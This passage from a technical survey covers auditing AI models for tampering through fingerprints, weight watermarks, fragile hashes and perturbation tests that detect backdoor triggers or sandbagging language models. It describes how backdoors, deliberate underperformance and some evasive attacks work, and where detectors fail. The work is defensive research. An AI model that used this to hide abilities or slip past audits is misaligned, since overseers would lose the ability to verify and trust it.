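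TrFP subtracts the average of each number over 200 prompts, which leaves a record of how the prompts differ. It then compares the two models' records by cosine similarity. Reordering the neurons has no effect, because the three numbers depend only on lengths. In a test of 56 models with a threshold of 0.5, TrFP matched all 98 related pairs and none of the 672 unrelated pairs.

That perfect score comes from the method's inventors, and other researchers can't always reproduce such results. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's attention shifts when changing one word reverses the meaning of a sentence, as when "parallel lines never intersect" becomes "always intersect". It reports similarities above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones. When Tang and colleagues ran AttnDiff, unrelated pairs averaged 0.75, and the method correctly rejected only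 28.6% of them. Tang and colleagues wrote their own sentence pairs, which may explain some of the difference. If it does, the fingerprint depends heavily on the choice of sentences and would be hard to rely on in a dispute.

TrFP's scores are also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. CodeLlama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, scored 0.999 against Llama 2. Quantized copies of three other models averaged 0.88 against the originals, though quantization is meant to leave behaviour almost unchanged.

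Xu and Sheng (2026) present the method that comes closest to detecting tampering in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*. Their fingerprint comes from a model's safety training. They run about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through the model and average each group's activations at each layer. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a *refusal vector*, the direction in which harmful prompts move the activations. The fingerprint is the average of these vectors over the middle layers.

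Xu and Sheng matched 76 derivatives to the correct one of six model families every time. Unrelated models had similarities below 0.1, but some modifications weakened the fingerprint considerably:

| Modification | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.97–0.99 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.80–0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merging with other models | 0.67–0.79 |
| Distillation (one model) | 0.57 |
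| Removal of safety training (two models) | about 0.5 |
| Pruning (one model) | 0.30 |

Most of these figures compare a derivative model with its base, but the distillation and pruning figures compare the derivative with a quantized copy of the base.

Xu and Sheng suggest that a drop in the score to about 0.5 could indicate that someone has tampered with a model's safety training. This is reasonable because the fingerprint depends on the behaviour that such an attacker wants to remove. But the distilled model scored almost as low and the pruned one even lower, though their safety training had not necessarily been attacked. Xu and Sheng also write that standard derivatives stay above 0.80, but their own results for merged and some fine-tuned models contradict this. The tampered group includes only two models, which makes it hard to set a threshold. A backdoor that didn't affect refusals might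 not change the score at all.

### Fingerprints that work through an API

All the fingerprints described above need access to the model's weights or activations. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLMPrint, which needs only a model's answers, though preparing the prompts requires the original model's weights. It uses about 300 prompts, each of which asks for a random word and ends with a string of tokens found by computer search. The search looks for a string that makes the original model slightly favour one chosen token over another and makes every other token unlikely. Each prompt therefore yields one bit, according to which of the two tokens the model favours.

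The auditor reads the suspect model's bits from its token probabilities. If the API doesn't provide these probabilities, the auditor can estimate them by sending each prompt 100 times and counting the answers. The suspect model counts as a descendant if the number of its bits that match the original's reaches a threshold, which the auditor sets using models known to be unrelated.

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on 463 further-trained and 230 quantized variants of five base models. With access to token probabilities, it recognised between 87.5% and 96.7% of the variants, depending on the base model and the type of change. With text alone, it recognised between 81% and 98%. The false positive rate never exceeded 1.5%. The variants it missed had often lost much of their general ability. For instance, the missed variants of one Mistral model did about 20% worse than the original on standard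 benchmarks.

Like LLMPrint, TamperNN uses markers where two answers are nearly tied, but it raises an alarm if even one answer changes. LLMPrint ignores a modest number of changed bits because fine-tuning will flip some of them.

### How a weight watermark works

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida et al., 2017) describes an early watermark stored in a model's weights. The owner chooses a message of T bits, a secret matrix X of random numbers with one row per bit, and one layer of the network to hold the watermark. Averaging that layer's weights over its filters gives a single list, w. The owner reads bit j by multiplying each entry of w by the matching entry in row j of X and adding the results. The bit is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative.

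An ordinary model would give a random message, so the owner has to train the weights to spell the right one. Let b_j be the intended bit, and let y_j = σ(X_j · w), where the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises

E = E_task − λ Σ_j [ b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j) ]

The first term is the usual loss for the task. The second is small when every sum has the correct sign and is far from zero, and λ sets how much this second term counts. A large network has so many weights that training can usually make both terms small with little drop in accuracy.

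This example uses the message 1011 and five weights, w = (0.4, −0.3, 0.1, 0.5, −0.2). The secret matrix has whole-number entries to make the sums easier to check, though real ones don't. The last two columns show what happens if later training moves the fifth weight from −0.2 to −0.3.

| Row of the secret matrix | Original sum | Bit | Sum after the change | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 2, 0, 1) | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
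| (−2, 1, 0, 1, 1) | −0.8 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| (0, −2, 1, 1, −1) | 1.4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1, −1, 1, 2) | 0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The fourth bit flips because its sum was close to zero. It contributes 0.64 to the loss, while the third bit contributes only 0.22, so training pushes hardest on the fourth, which is the weakest. More training with the watermark term would therefore have helped.

A real watermark is long enough to identify a model even if a few bits flip. An unmarked model matches each bit with probability ½, so it would match a four-bit message one time in 16, but at least 56 bits of a 64-bit message only about three times in ten billion. In tests on image classifiers, the watermark of Uchida and colleagues survived fine-tuning, and also survived pruning that removed 65% of the weights.

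The probability of a chance match is tiny only if the owner chose the secret matrix without looking at the suspect model. Anyone who has a model's weights can easily construct a matrix that extracts any message from them. An owner therefore needs to register the matrix with someone else before a dispute begins.

### Watermarks for language models

There is little evidence on how long weight watermarks last in language models. Tong and colleagues list a 2025 scheme that uses error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that the owner can recover the message even if some bits flip. But Zhang and colleagues warn that weight watermarks may weaken under pruning, quantization or heavy fine-tuning, and that a longer message can reduce the model's quality. The rearrangements that AWM has to undo are also a problem, because the owner reads the message by position. If a thief reorders the weights,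 the sums change even though the model's outputs stay the same.

Several recent schemes instead train the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, which the owner can check through an API. Xu and Sheng tested two of these on 48 modified models and got the secret response 52% and 58% of the time, while fingerprints that use a model's internals identified the right family every time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since producing a specific response is harder than being closest to the right one of six families.

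Xiong, Wu and colleagues report much better results in *iSeal*. A trusted authority uses a random key to create an encoder, a separate program that scrambles text. The owner trains the model to reconstruct certain texts from their scrambled versions. In a dispute, a judge sends scrambled texts to the suspect model and checks whether its answers are close enough to the originals. The encoder is not in the model, so a thief who has the weights can't study it. The owner could still verify the mark in all 12 language models tested, under more than ten kinds of attack. The verification success rate of earlier schemes dropped to 0% when the thief trained the model to forget the secret responses or altered its answers.

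These schemes can complicate an audit for backdoors, because a secret prompt that produces a secret response is a trigger, planted in much the same way as an attacker's. The owner authorized it, so it isn't tampering, but a customer who finds it can't easily know that. Owners who mark their models this way should probably tell auditors that a mark exists, even if they keep the prompt secret.

### Fragile watermarks

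Owners design the marks above to be *robust*, so that they survive changes to the model. A *fragile* watermark is meant to break whenever anyone edits the model, so a broken mark is a sign that the model has been changed.

A model's owner can build a fragile watermark by hiding a hash in the weights. The owner chooses 256 weights, calculates a 256-bit hash from a secret key and every bit of the model's weights except the lowest bit of those 256, then writes the hash into those lowest bits. In a common 16-bit format, this changes each chosen weight by about 0.1% at most and leaves a language model's billions of other weights unchanged. To check the model later, the owner recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. Any edit to the weights will almost certainly cause a mismatch. With a separate hash for each layer, the owner could also see which layers had changed.

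The main advantage over an ordinary file hash is that the reference value comes with the model, so the checker needs the key but no separate record. The limitations are otherwise the same.

An owner can embed both a robust and a fragile watermark, adding the fragile one last so that embedding the robust one doesn't break it. If both are intact, the model is the owner's original. If only the robust one remains, someone has modified the model.

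### The trade-off between surviving change and revealing it

Owners can't use a fingerprint or watermark to detect a change that leaves it intact. Making the mark more robust increases the number of changes it can't reveal, both malicious and harmless. A fine-tune that inserts a backdoor can use the same training method as a harmless one and move the weights no further, so a fingerprint that survives one will usually survive the other.

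With five fingerprints, ESF raises an alarm for nearly every quantized model, whereas LLMPrint identifies most quantized models as descendants of the original. These results are compatible, because a quantized model has changed but still derives from the original. LLMPrint suits an owner looking for stolen copies, who expects thieves to compress and fine-tune them. A hospital that approved one exact version of a model would need ESF or a hash, and would have to accept an alarm every time its supplier compressed the model to save memory.

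## Choosing the perturbation and computing the confidence shift

When a hash or fingerprint can't establish whether a model has been tampered with, an auditor can perturb the model's internals. The auditor has to choose which part to perturb, how strongly, and what to record.

### Ways to disturb a network

In the table, h_j is one of the activations leaving a layer, and ε stands for fresh random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

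| Perturbation | Formula | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on weights | W becomes W + σε | Permission to change weights, which can stay hidden | A new copy of the model for each random draw |
| Multiplicative noise per neuron | A neuron's weights w become (1 + δ)w, and its bias b becomes (1 + ξ)b | The same, plus gradients if the tester searches for harmful values | A new copy for each draw, plus any search |
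| Dropout at test time | h_j becomes 0 with probability p, and otherwise h_j / (1 − p) | Activations | One extra run for each draw |
| Ablation | h_j becomes 0 for a chosen neuron | Activations or weights | One run for each neuron or group |
| Rescaled normalization layers | γ becomes ωγ, and β becomes ωβ | Weights | One run for each rescaled version |
| Gaussian noise on activations | h_j becomes h_j + σε | Activations | One extra run for each draw |

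Adding Gaussian noise directly to the weights is slow for large models, so in some tests Tice and colleagues put the noise into LoRA adapters. An adapter adds the product of two small matrices to a weight matrix. If both matrices contain noise of standard deviation s and share an inner dimension (the rank) of r, each entry of the product has standard deviation √r · s². Tice and colleagues set s = r^¼ · √σ and treat the result as equivalent to direct noise of strength σ. But this value of s gives the product a standard deviation of rσ, or 8σ at the rank of 8 that they used. The two methods gave similar accuracy curves in a check on one Llama model, but a noise strength chosen for one may not suit the other.

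Multiplicative noise changes each weight in proportion to its size, so a weight of zero stays at zero. The tester can draw the multipliers at random or search for small ones that cause the most errors on clean images, as in *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The whole *BAN* check took 56 seconds for a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 19 minutes for one trained on larger photographs in 200 classes.

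Developers use dropout during training to keep a network from relying on a few neurons, and normally turn it off afterwards. Turning it back on for a test takes little work. Dividing the surviving activations by 1 − p, where p is the probability of dropping each one, keeps the average activation unchanged.

Dropout can easily miss a behaviour that depends on very few neurons. If one neuron carries the behaviour and p is 0.1, that neuron stays active in nine runs out of ten on average. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) has the same difficulty. It estimates the effect of random neuron failures with a Taylor expansion, and the estimate breaks down for a network in which all neurons but one have zero weights. Ablation would find such a neuron, but a large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons to try.

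Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which standardize the activations, multiply them by a learned number γ and add another, β. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) multiplies both γ and β by 1.5, starting with the last such layer and working backwards. It rescales several layers because rescaling only one sometimes required an unreasonably large factor and gave unstable results. The procedure has no randomness, so repeating a run gives the same result. The method depends on the architecture, and most language models use other kinds of normalization.

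Activation noise can target part of a prompt. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) perturbed every layer of a language model, but only while it processed one chosen sentence. An auditor could similarly perturb a suspicious passage without perturbing the question after it.

### Measuring the response

Let c be the answer the model gives without perturbation, and P_c its confidence in that answer. After k perturbed runs, the confidence shift is

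shift = P_c − (P_c⁽¹⁾ + P_c⁽²⁾ + … + P_c⁽ᵏ⁾) / k

where P_c⁽ⁱ⁾ is the confidence in the same answer c during run i. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, use this measure with dropout to find poisoned training images. Hou and colleagues use only the average on the right, without subtracting it from the original confidence.

Here is an example with an ordinary input and one that contains a trigger, each run three times under perturbation:

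| Input | Unperturbed | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average of runs | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Triggered | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The auditor has to keep measuring the probability of the class the model originally predicted, even when the perturbed model predicts a different one. Suppose that for the ordinary input, a second class receives probabilities of 0.60, 0.71 and 0.35 in the three runs. If the auditor recorded the highest probability in each run, whatever the class, the values would be 0.60, 0.71 and 0.40, and the shift would appear to be 0.40 instead of 0.66.

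The *flip share* is the fraction of perturbed runs in which the top answer changes. In this example it is two thirds, because the original class is still the top answer in the third run. An auditor who sees only labels can calculate the flip share, but it does not reflect a fall in confidence from 0.97 to 0.55 that leaves the label unchanged.

The auditor can also track the *entropy*, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, but it can stay the same even when the most likely answer changes. If three classes have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02, and noise changes them to 0.01, 0.97 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.15 before and after. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i), compares the original probabilities p_i with the perturbed ones q_i, and is 4.39 for the same change. Computing it requires the whole distribution, but some services return only the top few probabilities.

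Another option is the standard deviation of the confidence across perturbed runs. It can also mislead, since an input whose confidence falls to 0.30 in every run has a standard deviation of zero. Li and colleagues first tried a measure of this kind and found that it sometimes failed to separate poisoned images from clean ones.

For a language model, all these measures apply directly to a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. For a longer answer, the auditor can feed the original answer back through the perturbed model and average the log probabilities of its tokens. If the auditor wants to know whether the model is hiding an ability, the test score matters more than the confidence. The *improvement ratio* is the best score under noise divided by the score without noise, so a model that goes from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5.

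Each of these numbers describes the response at one noise strength. Plotting one of them against noise strength gives a *response curve*, which can reveal a score that rises before it falls, or two models that behave alike under weak noise but differently under strong noise.

### What small noise does to an output

For small changes to the weights, the first-order expansion behind tamper-sensitive fingerprints also predicts the effect of random noise. Adding σε to the weights moves an output by about σ(g · ε), where g is the output's gradient with respect to the weights. Each entry of ε has mean 0 and variance 1, and the entries are independent, so

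average movement ≈ 0

variance of the movement ≈ σ²‖g‖²

If the gradient has length 20 and σ is 0.001, the output typically moves by about 0.02. Doubling σ doubles the typical movement and quadruples the variance.

The auditor can measure the shift in confidence directly, but confidences near 1 have little room to move. A small change in a model's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.029 at a confidence of 0.97 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so the same small change in log-odds shifts the lower confidence about three times as far. A triggered input may therefore look stable partly because its confidence started closer to 1. To account for this, the auditor can compare inputs with similar starting confidence, or compare log-odds. In the worked example, the log-odds fall by 4.3 for the ordinary input and 0.7 for the triggered one between the original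 confidence and the average, so the difference remains large.

The formula also implies that weak noise is as likely to raise an output as to lower it. A drop in average confidence from 0.97 to 0.31 is far outside the range where this approximation holds, as are most of the effects that auditors look for in tampering tests. Auditors can still use the approximation to tell when the noise is too weak to produce those effects.

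A noise strength that counts as small in a narrow network may be too large in a wide one. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022) works out the exact effect of small weight noise on a network with one hidden layer. Noise in the second layer multiplies noise in the first, which adds a variance term proportional to σ⁴ times the number of hidden neurons. Each neuron contributes very little, but doubling the width doubles the term.

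Noise can also be so weak that rounding errors distort the results. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) uses noise to estimate gradients in a small image network. The estimates were stable for noise variances between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. Rounding errors made them inaccurate below 10⁻⁷, and above 10⁻³ the noise was too large for the linear approximation. These limits apply to that network, and language models that store weights in 16 bits will lose much larger changes to rounding.

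The auditor can check whether a given strength is within the linear range by plotting the average squared change in the output against σ on logarithmic axes. Within that range, the slope should be 2. *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (2021) makes this plot for image classifiers with noise added to their inputs, and finds a slope of 2 that no longer holds as the noise grows.

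### An earlier test with noisy images

Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) introduced the forerunner of these tests in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*. They added Gaussian noise to every pixel of the input images and recorded the share of noisy images for which a classifier's highest probability exceeded a cutoff, such as 0.95. They called the plot of this share against noise strength a *titration curve*, after the chemist's method of adding a solution little by little until a reaction occurs.

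Backdoored classifiers became very confident as noise replaced the image, although one might expect a classifier to become unsure. This happened because they assigned the noisy images to the attacker's target class. Most of the backdoors used a 3 × 3 patch of pixels as the trigger, and the table gives the results for those. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

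| Images and network | Noise strength σ | Clean model, share above 0.95 | Backdoored models, share above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 4 | 11% | 66–97% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10 | 19% | 94–99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 30 | 0.4% | 96–99.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 100 | 0% | 99–99.9% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 6 | 0.3% | 44–99.9% |

Every backdoored model tested scored 100% when the trigger was a watermark spread over the image. Each test took less than two seconds, compared with about 1.3 hours for Neural Cleanse, an established detector that tries to reconstruct the trigger. Pure noise worked about as well as noisy photographs, so the tester needed no data.

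Erichson and colleagues also checked the variance formula, using gradients with respect to pixels instead of weights, and found that it predicted the spread well for weak noise. Weak noise doesn't move an output in any particular direction on average, so the shift towards the target class must come from the network's nonlinear response to stronger noise.

The separation looks excellent, but each row has only one clean model, so the results give almost no information about how much clean models vary. The researchers also chose each noise strength after seeing where the clean and backdoored curves differed, which an auditor with a single suspect model can't do. A clean ResNet early in its training also became more confident as the noise increased, which is a possible false alarm. The researchers never applied the noise to the weights or activations, so the study doesn't show that internal perturbation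 would work as well.

### Which way the response should move

With internal perturbation, the predicted response depends on the kind of tampering and on what the auditor feeds the model.

| Case | Perturbation | Predicted response | Comparison | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered input to a backdoored image classifier | Dropout or rescaled normalization layers | Confidence barely moves | Ordinary inputs to the same model lose much of theirs | Li and colleagues; Hou and colleagues |
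| Ordinary inputs to a backdoored image classifier | Multiplicative noise per neuron | Wrong answers gather in the attacker's target class | Clean models make fewer errors, spread over more classes | Xu and colleagues |
| Test questions for a sandbagging language model | Gaussian noise on weights | The score may rise before it falls | Scores of other models rise little or not at all | Tice and colleagues |

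There is thus no single sign of tampering. An auditor who looks only for large confidence shifts would miss the triggered input, whose shift is suspiciously small. The confidence shift can also mislead in a sandbagging test. If noise makes a model switch from a confident, deliberately wrong answer to the right one, its confidence in the original answer drops, as it would in an ordinary model damaged by noise, so only the score distinguishes the two.

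These predictions are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Xu and colleagues attribute their result to noise spreading a clean model's errors evenly across all classes. But when Li and colleagues applied dropout to a clean CIFAR-10 model, about 60% of the clean training images whose labels flipped went to the same class. In backdoored models trained on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, most of the flipped clean images went to a class that wasn't the attacker's target. So a concentration of flipped images in one class doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, and that class isn't necessarily the target. The evidence for rising scores is also mixed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), noise often slightly raised the scores of password-locked models, but it often did the same when the password was present and the models weren't underperforming.

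### How strong the noise should be

The effect of a given Gaussian noise level σ varies widely between models. Fornasiere and colleagues measured how much activation noise each of eight language models could tolerate while still answering at least 95% of very easy questions correctly. The limit was 0.004 for a Mistral model and 0.27 for Seed-OSS-36B. Dropout limits varied much less, from 0.46 to 0.86. A Llama model and a Qwen model had the same dropout limit, 0.46, but the Qwen model tolerated ten times as much Gaussian noise. Differences in the size of the models' activations could explain this, because dropout removes a fixed share of the activations, whereas Gaussian noise adds a fixed amount.

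The best strength for weight noise also varies between models. Tice and colleagues saw the largest improvements at strengths ranging from 0.0004 for one Mistral model to 0.0052 for a password-locked DeepSeek model. In *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, a blog post on activation noise, the deeper the layer where noise was added, the less a model could take without losing accuracy.

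It is therefore better to choose the strength by its effect on inputs the auditor trusts. The right effect depends on the test:

- To find triggered images, the noise should break most ordinary predictions. Li and colleagues raise the dropout rate until about 80% of predictions on clean images flip, and Hou and colleagues rescale more layers until the model gets more than 60% of a small clean set wrong.
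- To find a hidden ability, the noise must leave that ability mostly intact. Tice and colleagues try 100 strengths up to 0.01, above which their models became incoherent.

If the auditor adjusts the strength separately for each model until 80% of predictions flip in both, the flip share can no longer distinguish them, and the auditor has to compare something else, such as where the flipped predictions go. When the suspect model is a fine-tune of a known base, it is simpler to give both models the same σ and even the same random draws.

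A language model may also be able to detect the test. In experiments by Fornasiere and colleagues, all eight models could identify which of two sentences the researchers had disturbed, most of them with perfect accuracy once the noise was strong enough. The models could still answer easy questions at these noise strengths, which are the ones an auditor would want to use.

### How many runs to make

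The number of runs needed for a reliable average depends on how much the confidence varies between runs. The three perturbed confidences of the ordinary input, 0.31, 0.22 and 0.40, have a standard deviation of 0.09, so their average has a standard error of 0.09 / √3, or about 0.05. This is small enough to distinguish a shift of 0.66 from one of 0.01. Li and colleagues also use three runs. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 81 runs, which an auditor might need to compare two models whose shifts differ by only a few hundredths.

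A search for hidden ability usually needs more runs, because only some random draws disrupt the sandbagging. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small reproduction on a Qwen model of work by Tice and colleagues, found that the score rose for some draws and not for others. Tice and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize sandbagging from the improvement ratio. Its accuracy rose from 85% with one series of noisy runs to 96% with five, although a simpler linear classifier stayed at about 87%.

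More runs also make a high improvement ratio more likely by luck, since the ratio uses the best score. Suppose noise only moves a score of 70% up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 100 runs will average about 7.5 points higher, which gives a ratio of 1.11 for a model with no hidden capability. The auditor should therefore test the suspect and comparison models with the same number of draws and the same strengths, then repeat the best setting with new questions to see whether the gain persists.

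The model must answer every question once for each draw at each strength, so 100 questions, 100 strengths and five draws require 50,000 answers. Tice and colleagues needed about 500 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, to run each model on each multiple-choice test, including repeats. Mathematics problems that required written reasoning took about five times as long, and computing for the whole project cost about $2,600. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that this many runs becomes expensive when the model works as an agent on long tasks. An auditor on a budget can start with a few widely spaced strengths and add more only where the curve has an unexpected shape.

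## Detecting trigger inputs by confidence that stays high

If the link between the trigger and the attacker's target class is the strongest one a backdoored image classifier has learned, damaging the model should change its answers on ordinary images before it changes its answers on images with the trigger. An image is therefore suspicious if the model stays confident about it after the damage.

PSBD, Li and colleagues' method, uses this idea to find poisoned images in a training set. The defender trains a model on the untrusted dataset, then runs the same images through it with dropout turned on. The defender also needs clean images from elsewhere, equal in number to 5% of the training set, but these don't need labels.

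### From dropout variance to the confidence shift

Li and colleagues first tried the standard deviation of the confidence across dropout runs, expecting it to be lower for poisoned images because networks seem to learn triggers more easily than ordinary features. This worked for BadNets, an attack that puts a small patch in the corner of the image. It failed for WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly, because the confidence sometimes varied as much for poisoned images as for clean ones, or more. They also tripled the pixel values before applying dropout, hoping to disrupt the ordinary features further, but this made the gap between clean and poisoned images even smaller for WaNet.

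WaNet may be harder to detect because, for every poisoned image, the attacker includes two others that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. This weakens the link between trigger and target.

The confidence shift did better. The full procedure is:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect dataset in the ordinary way, without dropout.
2. Turn dropout on at a range of rates, and record how often the predicted class changes, both for the training set and for the clean images.
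3. Choose the rate at which about 80% of predictions on the clean images change and the training set lags furthest behind.
4. Compute each training image's confidence shift over three runs, and flag the image if its shift is below the 25th percentile for the clean images.

Step 3 doesn't require knowing which images are poisoned. Suppose 10% of the training set is poisoned, and that at some dropout rate 80% of clean predictions change but no poisoned ones do. Then 72% of predictions change across the whole training set, 8 points fewer than on the clean images. The defender can measure that gap and look for the dropout rate that makes it widest. For BadNets and WaNet on CIFAR-10, this rule gave a dropout rate of 0.7.

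The threshold has to come from clean images, because the defender doesn't know how far confidence will shift on poisoned ones. It is set at the 25th percentile of the clean images' shifts, so if clean training images behave the same way, the defender will discard about a quarter of them. Li and colleagues consider this loss tolerable. The actual loss on CIFAR-10 was smaller, 13.6%, perhaps because a model is more confident on images it trained on, so its confidence has further to fall. But the rule will flag some images even in a clean dataset, so flagged images alone are not evidence of an attack.

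### The neuron bias account

Li and colleagues attribute the stability to what they call *neuron bias*. During training, some paths through the network become biased towards particular classes. An ordinary image normally contains enough detail to outweigh this bias. Dropout removes much of that detail, so the prediction shifts towards the class the path is biased to. Poisoning strengthens the path to the target class, so dropout shifts predictions for ordinary images towards that class. Predictions for triggered images stay stable because the model already assigns them to it.

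In the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, almost all the clean images that changed class moved to the target class. The researchers also compared the last convolutional layer's activations for an image with and without the trigger. They had little in common at first but became almost identical under dropout. In a model with no backdoor, images with and without the trigger changed class at similar rates, so the stability of images with the trigger comes from the poisoned training, not the trigger's appearance.

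This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish the mechanism. PSBD also works on Tiny ImageNet, where most of the drift is not towards the target, so the method can't depend on drift in that direction. The activation comparison shows what accompanies the drift, which may not be what causes it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method has little theory behind it.

### How well PSBD works

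The table compares PSBD with two methods that disturb the image instead of the model. STRIP blends the image with other images, and *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies its pixel values. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate, both averaged over seven attacks. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset | PSBD | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
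|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% / 13.6% | 68.9% / 10.7% | 89.9% / 24.4% |
| GTSRB | 95.5% / 19.2% | 61.4% / 9.9% | 45.4% / 33.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% / 12.1% | 53.8% / 9.5% | 72.2% / 25.1% |

PSBD's lowest detection rate here was 83.9%, on Tiny ImageNet, against an attack that poisons only images already belonging to the target class. It caught 88.6% of images poisoned by ISSBA, which hides a different invisible pattern in each image, and wrongly flagged 20.9% of clean images. Li and colleagues suspect that the ISSBA model had not learned its task well enough, since it classified only 45.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 61.5% for an unpoisoned model. When the attacker poisoned 5% of the data instead of 10%, the averages barely changed, but the detection rate for one attack on GTSRB fell to 84.4%.

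Even when PSBD catches nearly all the poisoned images, it also flags many clean ones. If 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were poisoned, PSBD at its average rates would flag about 4,970 poisoned images and 6,120 clean ones. Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to evade detectors, poisoned only about 500 images. PSBD caught 98.2% of them but would also flag about 9,100 clean images. This is fine for deleting suspicious data and retraining, but much less useful for showing that a particular image was planted.

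All these detection rates come from one 18-layer architecture and small images. The drift also appeared in a second, older architecture, but Li and colleagues didn't test vision transformers, which work quite differently.

### Enlarging the normalization layers

Hou and colleagues found the same stability when they enlarged a network's batch normalization parameters. Their method, IBD-PSC, screens images as they reach a deployed model, so the defender doesn't have to train anything and needs only 100 clean images.

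The defender first finds k, the number of final normalization layers that must be enlarged to ruin the model's accuracy on the clean images. They then make five copies of the model, with the last k, k + 1, and so on up to k + 4 layers enlarged by a factor of 1.5. Every incoming image goes through all five copies. If their average confidence in the original model's answer is above 0.9, the defender treats the image as triggered. The extra time is negligible when all the copies are already in memory, but the five copies take up additional memory.

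Enlarging these parameters makes the activations larger. Hou and colleagues prove that, if the activations follow a mixture of normal distributions, a backdoored network will assign any input to the target class once a layer's activations are large enough. A triggered image is already assigned to that class, so its label doesn't change. The proof makes the result less surprising but doesn't guarantee it, because it covers enlarging one layer's parameters as much as necessary, while the method modestly enlarges those of several layers.

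Across seven attacks, IBD-PSC had an average AUC of 0.992 on CIFAR-10, 0.969 on GTSRB and 0.990 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Like PSBD, it can also screen a training set. In a test with three attacks on CIFAR-10, it detected every poisoned image with almost no false alarms. This looks better than PSBD, although Li and colleagues did not include IBD-PSC in their comparison.

If damage pushes clean images towards the target class, clean images that belong to that class should keep their label and look triggered. This happened with WaNet, where IBD-PSC wrongly flagged 69.2% of them, compared with 8.2% of clean images from other classes. But with BadNets it flagged only 0.2% of them, a lower rate than for the other classes. Hou and colleagues unexpectedly saw clean target-class images move to classes that are harder to learn, and leave this for future work. A defender should check the false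 positive rate for each class, because a low average can hide a very high rate in one class.

### What perturbing the model adds

SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixels by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and counts how many of the five brightened copies get the same predicted label as the original. It needs only predicted labels, so unlike PSBD and IBD-PSC, it works through an API.

The drawback of multiplying pixel values is that they are capped at 255, whereas a model's parameters have no such limit. Tripling turns both 100 and 200 into 255, so the difference between them disappears. A white trigger patch can vanish into a background that has also turned white. A clean picture made up mostly of black and white hardly changes, so it keeps its label and looks triggered.

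Hou and colleagues also tested a version of IBD-PSC that, like SCALE-UP, uses only labels. This helps separate the benefit of disturbing the model from the benefit of reading its confidence. The table gives the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that each method wrongly flagged, first for the target class and then for the other classes.

| Attack | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC, labels only | IBD-PSC, confidence |
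|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.7% / 29.0% | 0.4% / 9.8% | 0.2% / 1.9% |
| Blend (a faint picture over the image) | 54.3% / 19.8% | 22.6% / 3.4% | 18.3% / 2.6% |
| ISSBA | 93.9% / 20.7% | 20.9% / 3.0% | 17.2% / 0.6% |
| WaNet | 76.7% / 28.1% | 81.4% / 10.1% | 69.2% / 8.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from disturbing the model, and confidence adds a smaller amount. For WaNet's target class, neither helps much.

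These comparisons may understate SCALE-UP's performance. Guo and colleagues report that it reached an AUC of at least 0.918 against WaNet on CIFAR-10, whereas Hou and colleagues got 0.672. Hou and colleagues also report an average of 0.731 for SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10, but their seven individual figures average 0.87.

IBD-PSC also did worse in a later test by Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on it. Their paper, *TED++*, compared it with their own method over a different set of attacks, and its average AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.888. The main problem was *source-specific* triggers, which work only on images from certain classes, as when a sticker makes a model misread stop signs but no other sign. Against one such attack, SSDT, IBD-PSC did little or no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.485 on CIFAR-10, 0.531 on GTSRB and 0.335 on Tiny ImageNet. SCALE-UP did no better on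 CIFAR-10 or GTSRB.

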